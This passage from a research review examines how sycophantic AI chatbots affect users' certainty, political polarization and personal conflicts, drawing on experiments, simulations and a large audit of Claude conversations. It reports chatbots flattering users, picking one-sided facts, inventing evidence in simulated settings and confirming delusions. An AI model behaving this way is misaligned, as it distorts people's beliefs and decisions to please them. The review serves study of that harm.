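a polarizing effect as large as the ordinary chatbot's depolarizing one. This is only a rough guide, because it extends the line well beyond the average for either chatbot and because the chatbot's arguments depended partly on what users wrote.

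*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how true but selective information can mislead. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule from examples. If the rule were "any three increasing numbers", someone might guess "three increasing even numbers". A chatbot that tries to be helpful may respond with examples that fit the guess, such as 4, 8, 10 and 12, 14, 20. These also fit the true rule, so the chatbot hasn't made a mistake, but the person never sees an example such as 3, 7, 8, which would show that the guess was wrong.

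Even a perfectly logical person would grow more confident in the wrong rule if they believed that the examples came from the true one. Only about one in eight sets of three increasing numbers is all even, so each all-even example is about eight times as likely under the person's guess as under the true rule. Two of these examples would multiply the odds of the guess by about 64.

Real participants reacted much less strongly. Those who used GPT without any instruction to flatter became 5.4 points (0.24 SD) more confident between the first and third rounds. This compares the same people before and after, so some of the rise may have come from growing used to the task. The rise is still a reason not to assume that ordinary chatbots always supply the missing counterarguments. Chatbots can do so when users describe a choice between two options, but may not when users ask for examples of something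 they already believe.

### What experts expected

Before publishing their results, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the outcome of their experiment. Nearly 85% correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82.3% also predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices apart. Senior and junior researchers were about equally likely to predict this.

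About 14% predicted that the chatbot would narrow the gap between choices, but most of them apparently expected flattery to backfire, perhaps because people would see through it. If they had been right, a more sycophantic chatbot would have narrowed the gap further. Instead, it narrowed the gap less. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would weaken this effect.

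The survey may have encouraged respondents to predict polarization, since it defined sycophancy at the start and then asked them to assume the chatbot was sycophantic. The respondents were also volunteers from academic mailing lists. Even so, the size of the majority suggests that expert agreement is poor evidence of how chatbots affect people. Most of the experts correctly predicted what the chatbot would say but were wrong about its effect, and many people made a similar mistake about filter bubbles.

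### Advice about personal conflicts

The most widely reported experiments concern quarrels with friends, partners and relatives. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models endorsed users' actions, and found that the models did so "49% more often than humans". This could mean a relative increase of 49 percent or a difference of 49 percentage points.

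The published figure of 49 means percentage points, as the detailed results in an earlier version of the paper show (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). When people asked for personal advice, human answers endorsed their actions 39% of the time, while the models did so 87% of the time on average, with a range of 77% to 94%. The gap was therefore 48 points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did. A rate 49 percent higher than 39% would be 58%, which is below the rate of every model tested. The published figure is probably an average of the gaps in three sets of questions, which were 48, 51 and 47 points.

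Most answers neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticized the user, and these rates leave those answers out. Including them gives different rates.

| | Clearly endorsed the user | Clearly criticized the user | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Average across the models' answers | 25% | 3% | 72% |

The models endorsed people about twice as often as humans did, but criticized them only about a sixth as often. Chatbots differ from humans mainly in how rarely they tell people they are wrong. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columns, which may be blunter than the friend or spouse a person would otherwise have asked.

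Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either sided with them or criticized them. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either sided with them or criticized them. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a seven-point scale, when the reply or chatbot sided with them.

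| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labeled as coming from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were considerably smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because participants knew much more about their own conflicts than a chatbot could, but they were still large by the standards of the feed experiments. The chatbot's feedback also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

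A warmer or more neutral tone didn't change these judgments. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, said the effect depended on what the AI told people about their actions (Fortune, 2026). Labeling a reply as AI-generated made people trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on how right they felt. That influence was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective. Agreement may itself create that impression, since Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

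The sycophantic chatbot considered the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, far less often than the critical chatbot did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrow focus made people less willing to make up with the other person. If the same happened in political conversations, a chatbot could make users less sympathetic to their opponents without insulting anyone, but the experiments didn't test this.

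### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments comes from their comparison groups. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, people who used the more sycophantic chatbot ended up 0.18 SD further apart than people who used the ordinary one, and about as far apart as people who used no chatbot. Without the no-chatbot group, they would have reported that sycophancy polarizes people and missed that neither chatbot widened the gap.

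Cheng and colleagues used only two conditions, with a greater contrast between them. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, one chatbot's replies were sycophantic and the other's were polite but critical. In the live conversations, people rated their belief that they were in the right at an average of about 5.2 out of 7 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. The experiment can't show how much of that difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, which is the problem Tappin raised.

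The team says it left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. That is a good reason, but it doesn't justify leaving out a group that talks to no chatbot.

Rathje and colleagues had a suitable control group and still found that sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme, so the comparison group can't explain everything. But their sycophantic chatbots had been told to agree, and people rarely encounter agreement that strong by default. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them favored the user's side, but none as much as the deliberately sycophantic chatbot, and about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot is therefore a reasonable stand-in for those that people used in early 2026.

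For personal conflicts, the difference between deliberate and ordinary sycophancy may be smaller. When Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from their live experiment to continue, both models endorsed users about as often as the sycophantic chatbot had. The earlier replies could have influenced how the models continued the conversations, but the result suggests that the sycophantic half of the experiment was fairly realistic, while the critical half was not.

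Instructions still don't explain why Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme while Conlon and Schwardmann's had no detectable polarizing effect. The type of question probably explains part of the difference. Few people have a settled view on how many tedious counting jobs to do for 25 cents each, so a chatbot can easily mention something they hadn't considered, whereas most American adults have heard the main arguments about abortion many times.

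In the earlier example, suppose the user is a partisan who already knows four of the five arguments on each side. A chatbot that raises three arguments for the user's side and two against now supplies, on average, 0.6 new supporting arguments and 0.4 new opposing ones. The same chatbot that pulled the user back before now pushes them slightly further the way they were leaning. The push is weak, which fits the null result for unmodified chatbots. A chatbot that gave all five supporting arguments and no opposing ones would push harder, as the sycophantic versions did. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may polarize people more on questions tied to their identity.

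*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested how a chatbot affects attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank candidates instead of choosing one. The experiment varied whether the AI's information favored or opposed the system and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. Biased information strongly affected people's attitudes toward this little-known policy, while sycophancy had a smaller but significant effect. On an unfamiliar issue, a chatbot's own bias may therefore matter more than its eagerness to please. If the chatbot gives everyone the same slant, that bias would tend to move users in the same direction instead of driving them apart.

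The experiments also differed in whether they measured opinions or choices. People risk no money by telling a survey that they support gun control more strongly than before, but most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could lose money by choosing badly, so they may have treated the chatbot's advice more critically. This explanation is plausible but has weaker evidence than the others, because the experiments that measured opinions also used different topics from those that measured choices. To test it, researchers would have to measure both on the same issue.

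| | Rathje and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Familiar political issues | Mostly unfamiliar economic and social decisions | Personal conflicts |
| Compared with | A conversation about pets | No chat | A critical reply or chatbot |
| Effect of deliberate sycophancy | More extreme and more certain | No detectable polarization; more certain | Surer of being right; less willing to make up |
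| Effect of an ordinary chatbot | No significant increase in extremity | Choices closer together; more certain | Not tested |

The first column is the most relevant to the prediction about politics because of its topics, while the second has the most precise estimates. Neither suggests that one conversation with an ordinary chatbot makes the typical person noticeably more extreme. The effect on certainty is more of a concern, because people became more certain with the ordinary chatbot even as their choices moved closer together.

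### Whether users want more agreement

If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, competition could make chatbots more sycophantic. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred and chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. After the live conversations, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

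Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference. On a five-point scale, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a later task, a marginally significant difference. To encourage honest answers, the team gave a randomly selected 1% of participants the chatbot they chose. These differences are tiny, but they make a strong preference for the sycophantic chatbot unlikely. The underlying model mattered more to people, who were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

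These findings are compatible because the experiments offered different choices. Rathje's and Cheng's teams compared chatbots that agreed with users to ones that opposed them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. People may like a chatbot to be on their side but gain nothing from further flattery. If so, companies' chatbots may already be close to the level of agreement users like best. That would fit Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that models released since 2024 show no significant trend toward more sycophancy.

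But the ideal level could be higher for politics. Someone deciding how to invest loses money by listening to flattery, while someone with a mistaken opinion about immigration usually suffers no harm from it and may enjoy having it confirmed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to want a chatbot's help with complex decisions and those with a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones. They were trying to get decisions right, which may not be the goal of people who talk about politics for pleasure.

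Chatbots need not polarize people, even if people strongly prefer agreement. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, participants enjoyed the validation but became more extreme mainly because of the one-sided facts. A developer could therefore keep a chatbot warm and encouraging while having it present the evidence on both sides, and might lose few users.

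## Repeated use: how beliefs move over many agreeable conversations

Most of these experiments measured the effect of one conversation, but people go back to their chatbots for months. Over that time, a user might grow steadily more certain, or might learn to ignore the chatbot's agreement because it is constant. In formal models, certainty can build up even in someone who reasons perfectly. The evidence from real people is more limited but less alarming. Certainty did not build up in a three-week trial, and in two experiments with partisan chatbots, the effects on people's feelings toward the parties mostly faded within weeks.

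### How much an agreement is worth

Agreement is evidence for a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. Bayes' rule says by how much. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(agrees if true) / P(agrees if false).

Suppose a user is 60% sure of a claim, so the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An honest adviser agrees 90% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, so each agreement triples the odds. A sycophantic adviser agrees 90% of the time if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, so each agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.125.

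| The user treats the adviser as | After one agreement | After three agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 82% | 98% |
| Sycophantic | 63% | 68% |

After three agreements, a user who mistakes the sycophant for an honest adviser is 98% sure of the claim, when the evidence justifies only 68%. The sycophant would have to agree 28 times in a row to justify 98%. The mistake matters because the sycophant agrees with a false claim all three times in 51% of cases, compared with under 3% for the honest adviser.

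A sycophant provides much more information when it disagrees than when it agrees. It objects to 10% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so one objection halves the odds that a claim is true and outweighs five agreements.

The table also treats the three agreements as independent, as if they came from advisers who had never spoken to one another. A chatbot that repeats itself provides little new evidence. If its second and third answers only restate the first, the user's belief should move no further than the figures in the first column.

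### Simulated spirals

The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 reported cases of people becoming convinced of outlandish ideas during long chatbot conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies how this could happen by simulating a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly.

The user begins 50% sure of a true claim. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to how sure they are of it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth. It reports one of them at random when it is being impartial, but when it is being sycophantic it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, making up evidence if necessary. The team varied the share of sycophantic replies and ran 10,000 conversations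 at each level. They counted a conversation as a spiral if the user became at least 99% sure that the claim was false.

When the user assumed the chatbot was impartial, spirals were rare if that assumption was correct. They became significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic, and happened in half of conversations when all replies were sycophantic. In the other half, the user became just as sure of the truth. A group of undecided people could therefore split into two confident camps, depending mostly on which opinion each person happened to voice early on.

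A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, produced fewer spirals at every level, so invented evidence was only part of the cause.

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. One was to restrict the chatbot to true facts, which reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. The numbers in the model show why. When the user voices the false opinion, each of the two facts has a 40% chance of supporting it, so the chance that at least one does is

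1 − 0.6² = 64%.

With ten facts to choose from, the chance would be over 99%. On most political questions, a chatbot can surely find a true fact for either side.

The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. A user who has been told this knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and estimates from the conversation how sycophantic it is. Spirals became much rarer, but they still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the risk fell because the flattery was easy to notice. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is harder to handle because it is informative often enough to be worth listening to. Combining the two remedies did not remove the risk, since flattery is harder to recognize when the chatbot selects true statements than when it makes things up.

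For the informed user, though, the remaining risk is small. This user's assumptions about the chatbot are correct, so when they are 99% sure of something, they are wrong about 1% of the time. Averaged over all levels of sycophancy, spirals can therefore occur in at most about 1% of their conversations. If that rate applied to a popular chatbot, it would still affect a lot of people.

In the simulations, sycophancy makes a spiral more likely, but users who start out more confident of the truth spiral less often. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* overstates this result when it reports that the model proves the spiral is "structurally guaranteed", however skeptical the user is at first.

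The model also leaves out every source of information other than the chatbot. When a user keeps voicing the false opinion to a fully sycophantic chatbot that reports only true facts, the chatbot's facts support the falsehood in 64% of rounds and the truth in 36%, a net push of 0.28 facts per round toward the falsehood. An impartial fact from elsewhere pushes the user toward the truth by 0.2 facts on average, so one such fact per round would slow the drift and two would reverse it. The simulations therefore better describe someone who listens only to the chatbot than a typical user, who gets political information from many places.

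Real people may be worse than the informed user at discounting agreement. Chandra and colleagues point out that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose spirals made the news, kept spiraling even after they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy. Other research they cite found that some people who noticed the flattery grew skeptical, while others didn't mind it or even welcomed it. Warnings do seem to help somewhat. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that participants were harder to persuade if they had read a brief general warning before talking with a chatbot that tried to change their views. But those chatbots were arguing with people, and people may be less inclined to apply a warning to a chatbot that agrees with them.

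### Growing certain without learning anything

The number-rule experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* examined a similar problem, in which users see examples that fit their guess but don't test it. Batista and Griffiths also prove that users who rely on such examples become increasingly certain but, as a group, get no closer to the truth.

For example, suppose 1,000 people are each 60% sure of a claim. Each has a 60% chance of voicing it and getting evidence for it, and a 40% chance of voicing the opposite and getting evidence for that. Individuals drift toward one end or the other, until about 600 are nearly certain that the claim is true and about 400 are nearly certain that it is false. The group's average belief stays at 60%, so a survey that reported only the average would not show the change.

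Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people three rounds to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three had to be even. The first example was always 2, 4, 6, and a GPT-5.1 chatbot chose the later examples in one of five ways.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
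| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| No special instruction, but told to be agreeable | 11.8% | Not reported |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. Their confidence also dropped sharply, and appropriately, because the examples kept refuting their guesses. People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Instructions to be enthusiastic and validating don't appear to have made their results worse, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that the choice of facts matters more than praise.

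The task was abstract and took the median participant about five minutes, so it shows little about political opinions, which people base on more than the last three examples they saw. The size of the gap in confidence is also somewhat uncertain, because 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made people's choices more accurate, probably because it raised some opposing arguments. This one, however, seldom gave the examples that would have shown people their guess was wrong. Over many conversations, the effect should therefore depend less on how often the chatbot agrees than on whether it keeps raising arguments and examples that contradict what the user believes.

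### Hoping for one thing and expecting another

Both of these models treat sycophancy as support for what the user believes. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) separates what people believe from what they would like to be true. In its model, the AI has more information than the user about some fact. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice toward what the user hopes to hear.

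People who understand this tilt can subtract the predictable part. They still learn less than they would from an honest adviser, because the AI's advice also changes less when the facts change, and they can't correct for that. People who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs, and they become polarized and radicalized.

The model's most surprising result is that distortion is mildest when people's hopes and expectations coincide, and matters most when they differ. Ruth, the invented supporter of stricter gun laws, hopes that such laws save lives and already expects that they do, so a chatbot that tells her so changes little. Another supporter might hope the same but have doubts after reading some discouraging research, and reassurance could remove those doubts even if they were well founded. If the model is right, partisans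 who have begun to suspect that their side is wrong are more at risk than those deepest in an echo chamber.

In the model, users who know less also get less informative and more tilted advice. Greater sophistication among users helps them interpret the AI's messages but can make those messages less informative. These results are deduced from assumptions about the AI's objectives and need testing. Egorov and Sonin suggest starting by varying a user's stated hopes and stated expectations separately to see how the advice changes, which would show how far the advice depends on the facts.

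### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment on sycophancy to last several weeks. The team recruited 1,400 American adults and analyzed data from 1,364. One group used a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, another used a neutral version, and a third used a version that challenged their views. A control group used no chatbot. Over three weeks, each chatbot user had 12 conversations of at least seven turns. They discussed personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, that the team had chosen because uncritical support could do some harm.

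The main comparison was between the sycophantic and neutral chatbots.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 SD lower) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
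| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference |
| Certainty about one's own perspective | No significant difference |

By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. Their satisfaction seems to have dropped because they were comparing those people with the chatbot, since the people themselves had not changed. But the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory outcome, and they compared this group with people who used a neutral chatbot, so the drop doesn't show that people were less satisfied than they would have been without any chatbot.

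The certainty result is the most relevant to the spiral models. Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly from session to session, and it was no higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. People also did not come to think more highly of themselves, although Rathje and colleagues had found that effect after a single conversation.

This is some evidence against the idea that agreement makes people more certain in general. But the trial didn't test whether people become more certain of one belief when a chatbot repeatedly supports it. Participants chose from 16 topics, so their 12 conversations could involve different beliefs, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. The trial also didn't measure political attitudes.

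It does bear on politics indirectly. Friends and relatives dilute a chatbot's influence and sometimes object to what it has told the user. If people came to prefer the chatbot's advice, they would lose some of that protection. So far this is only a possibility, since participants spent as much time with other people as before.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot and choose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, well above the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference, but they compared the sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot was colder than the chatbots most people use, because a second program removed any validating language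 from its replies.

### How quickly the effects fade

Whether small effects add up depends partly on how much of each one remains by the next conversation. Two experiments on people's feelings toward political parties suggest that very little remains.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, explained their position, and then had a short conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The baseline was the condition closest to sycophancy, in which the chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's own party and agreed with them.

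Compared with that baseline, affective polarization was 5.3 points lower after a conversation with an opposing partisan who agreed and 3.1 points lower after one with a fellow partisan who disagreed. No group's own positions became detectably more or less extreme relative to the baseline. At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey, and nearly all the differences had disappeared, except that people who had talked with a disagreeing member of their own party still saw that party's views as further from their own.

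Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether the agreeable chatbot raised polarization or the others lowered it. But if the agreeable chatbot had done lasting harm that the others didn't, the gap between the groups should have lasted too. The follow-up is therefore mildly reassuring about single conversations.

The second experiment had a better control group. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had 1,104 Democrats talk with either a chatbot that played a typical Republican or one that discussed cats and dogs. Right afterward, those who had talked with the "Republican" felt 0.46 SD warmer toward Republicans than the control group. A week later, the difference was 0.05 SD and no longer significant. Combining this experiment with an earlier one gave an estimate of 0.12 SD after a week, so a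 little of the effect may survive.

Changes in what people believe have lasted longer. The experiments on conspiracy theories and political opinions still found effects one or two months later. Perhaps people can remember an argument, or at least its conclusion, after the mood of the conversation has passed.

A simple formula shows what this means for repeated use. If each conversation has an effect of size a, and a fraction r of the accumulated effect remains by the next one, the total just after a conversation eventually levels off at

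a / (1 − r).

For feelings, the second experiment implies that r is about 0.05/0.46 = 0.11 after a week, so weekly conversations would build up to only about 1.1 times the effect of one. For opinions, r was about 0.4 a month after people talked with GPT-4o, so monthly conversations would build up to about 1.7 times the effect of one. More frequent conversations would have a larger total effect. But the formula probably overstates the buildup, because it assumes that the tenth conversation on a subject has as much effect as the first. By the earlier estimate, a typical user has a political conversation with a chatbot only about once every 2.5 to 20 weeks, which leaves feelings plenty of time to recover.

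These rates come from chatbots that argued with people or introduced them to the other side. None of these studies measured how quickly certainty fades after a chatbot agrees with someone. The certainty might last longer if the user keeps returning to the same subject. In the experiment on X, the accounts that people had followed probably helped preserve the effect, and a chatbot's stored profile of the user's opinions could do the same.

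### From users to models and back

Model training can also reinforce beliefs, more slowly. People tell chatbots what they think, developers train new models partly on what people write and approve of, and the new models repeat those views to everyone. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop could entrench false beliefs across a whole population, because users would take the chatbot's answer as independent confirmation when it was partly based on their own opinions.

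In their mathematical model, everyone tries to estimate some quantity from their own observations and from what the AI reports. The AI in turn learns from its users. Let N be the number of participants, including the AI, λ₁ how much the AI trusts each user's stated belief, and λ₂ how much each user trusts the AI's. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

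the feedback amplifies itself, and the group never settles on the truth, however much evidence its members collect. Below the threshold, they all get there in the end. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to cross it.

For one user with a personal chatbot, N − 1 is 1, so the product of the two trust levels has to exceed 1. This means that at least one of the two, user or chatbot, must trust the other's view more than its own. If the chatbot adopts whatever its user believes, the product could exceed 1 even with a slightly skeptical user.

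If everyone uses the same model, the loop should pull them toward the same beliefs, which is closer to the opposite of polarization. Qiu and colleagues note that personalization would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. The loop would resemble a filter bubble only in that case.

In simulations, 100 AI agents repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that summarized the agents' own opinions, and the agents converged on fairly extreme views of four contested topics. This evidence is suggestive at best, because language models playing people may well defer to an authority more readily than people do.

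They also tested whether diversity fell in what people wrote to ChatGPT in the WildChat collection. Among ideas about morality, politics and religion, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. On the team's main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three model version updates. When the team followed individual heavy users, all six estimates pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the one based on the main measure was not.

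Even a clear decline would not show that anyone's beliefs had changed, because people may ask about a narrower range of subjects once they learn what a chatbot is good for. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomized experiments. Their model also leaves out things that work against the loop, such as fact-checking and training that doesn't rely on human opinion. If training on users' approval were steadily making chatbots more agreeable, newer models should be more sycophantic, but Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend and did not find it.

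### Whether the harm falls on a few people

An average effect near zero could hide serious harm to a small number of users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's view of reality. Conversations received the most severe rating when Claude confirmed a delusion or presented fabricated information.

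About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, got that rating. About 0.048%, or one in 2,100, showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent angry messages because of that belief. Claude contributed most often through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright fabrication. In most of the groups of conversations the team examined, the distortion grew as the conversation went on and the user sought confirmation, got it and built on it. This is much like the spiral that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

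The team also counted conversations in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to Claude. The combined risk from all these problems varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with about 5% of those about society and culture and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. Problems were also more common when users were in distress, were emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. These are correlations, and a crisis could lead someone both to confide in a chatbot and to form strange beliefs.

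The study counts conversations, not people, and this makes a great difference to how concentrated the harm is. Suppose that everyone has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year. If the 0.048% of conversations with a distorted belief were spread randomly among users, the share of users who had at least one in a year would be

1 − (1 − 0.00048)^520 ≈ 22%.

But if these conversations all involved people for whom one conversation in five went this way, only 0.24% of users would be affected. Sharma and colleagues could not link a user's conversations to one another, so they could not tell which of the two is closer to the truth. The links with distress and attachment make it likely that the conversations are at least somewhat concentrated among certain users. Either way, the true number of distorted beliefs is probably higher than the chats show, because people don't always reveal there what they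 have come to believe.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no such concentration. Their sycophantic chatbot's effects were not significantly larger for people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. But they measured mild changes in ordinary users, and their trial was far too small to detect a rare and severe harm. If 0.24% of people were highly susceptible, a group of about 340 would contain about one. Sycophancy may well affect many people slightly and a few disastrously, and a study designed to detect one of these effects could miss the other.

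User ratings would not reliably reveal the severe cases. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which the user had adopted a distorted belief, presumably because the user didn't know it was distorted. Users rated conversations much less positively when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

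Training directly on such ratings could make the problem worse, though not every training signal does. Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among up to 32 responses to prompts designed to bring out this behavior. This did not much change how often the responses were harmful.

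## A worked prediction and the study that would test it

After a year of ordinary chatbot use, the average American user is probably a little more certain of their political opinions. Their attitude extremity and affective polarization have probably changed by less than 0.03 SD in either direction. No experiment has lasted a year, so this prediction combines results from shorter ones with several assumptions.

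### How many relevant conversations people have

The prediction compares chatbot users with the same people in an imagined year without chatbots, when they would have relied on search engines, newspapers and friends. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 24% of adults used chatbots at least daily in February 2026, 25% used them less often, and 51% did not use them.

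By the earlier estimate, the average user has about ten conversations a week, or 520 a year. Zu found political content in 2.3% of North American conversations, so the average user has about

520 × 0.023 ≈ 12

political conversations a year. In the same collection, users stated a political position in only 8.2% of political conversations, which would be about one a year. The prediction counts all 12, because a chatbot can also guess a user's politics from their wording or from stored memories. If the 12 conversations are divided evenly among ten political issues, each issue comes up 1.2 times a year.

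### How much of each effect lasts

In the experiments that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a conversation with a persuasive chatbot moved opinions by 12.9 points. After a median of ten months, 1.9 points remained, or 15%. Earlier research had found about 40% remaining after one month. If effects fade along a curve through these points, and conversations happen evenly throughout the year, about 27% of the average conversation's effect remains at the end. For a given issue, the effect after a year is therefore

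1.2 × 0.27 ≈ 0.32

times the effect immediately after one conversation. A year of ordinary use should change the average user's opinions less than a single conversation does in an experiment that measures them straight afterward.

Any of the 12 conversations could change someone's affective polarization (how they feel about the parties), but these changes fade much faster. In experiments with partisan chatbots, about 11% of the effect remained after a week and almost none after four weeks. Averaged over a year, about 1% of each conversation's initial effect remains, so the 12 conversations together have about 0.13 times the initial effect of one.

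### The prediction

All effects in the table are in standard deviations (SD). The confidence column gives a judgment of how likely the true average for users is to fall within the predicted range.

| Outcome | Right after one conversation | Calculated effect after a year | Predicted range for users | Predicted range for all US adults | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude extremity | −0.10 to 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.03 | −0.015 to 0.015 | 75% |
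| Certainty | 0 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | 0 to 0.05 | 60% |
| Affective polarization | −0.10 to 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.03 | −0.015 to 0.015 | 70% |

The figures for all adults are half those for users, on the assumption that nonusers are unaffected.

The lower figure for extremity comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's study, in which an ordinary chatbot moved each side about 0.10 SD toward the other. Most of the decisions in that study were unfamiliar to participants and few were political, so an effect this large is unlikely on familiar issues. The upper figure is the largest effect that *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* could plausibly have missed, given the size of its groups.

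Conlon and Schwardmann also found that using a chatbot raised certainty by 0.12 to 0.14 SD compared with deciding immediately. The effect of having a chatbot could be smaller, because someone without one might have become more certain by looking the question up. The predicted range still extends to 0.10 SD because nobody has measured how quickly this certainty fades. Some of the added certainty may also be justified, since the chatbot made people's answers more accurate.

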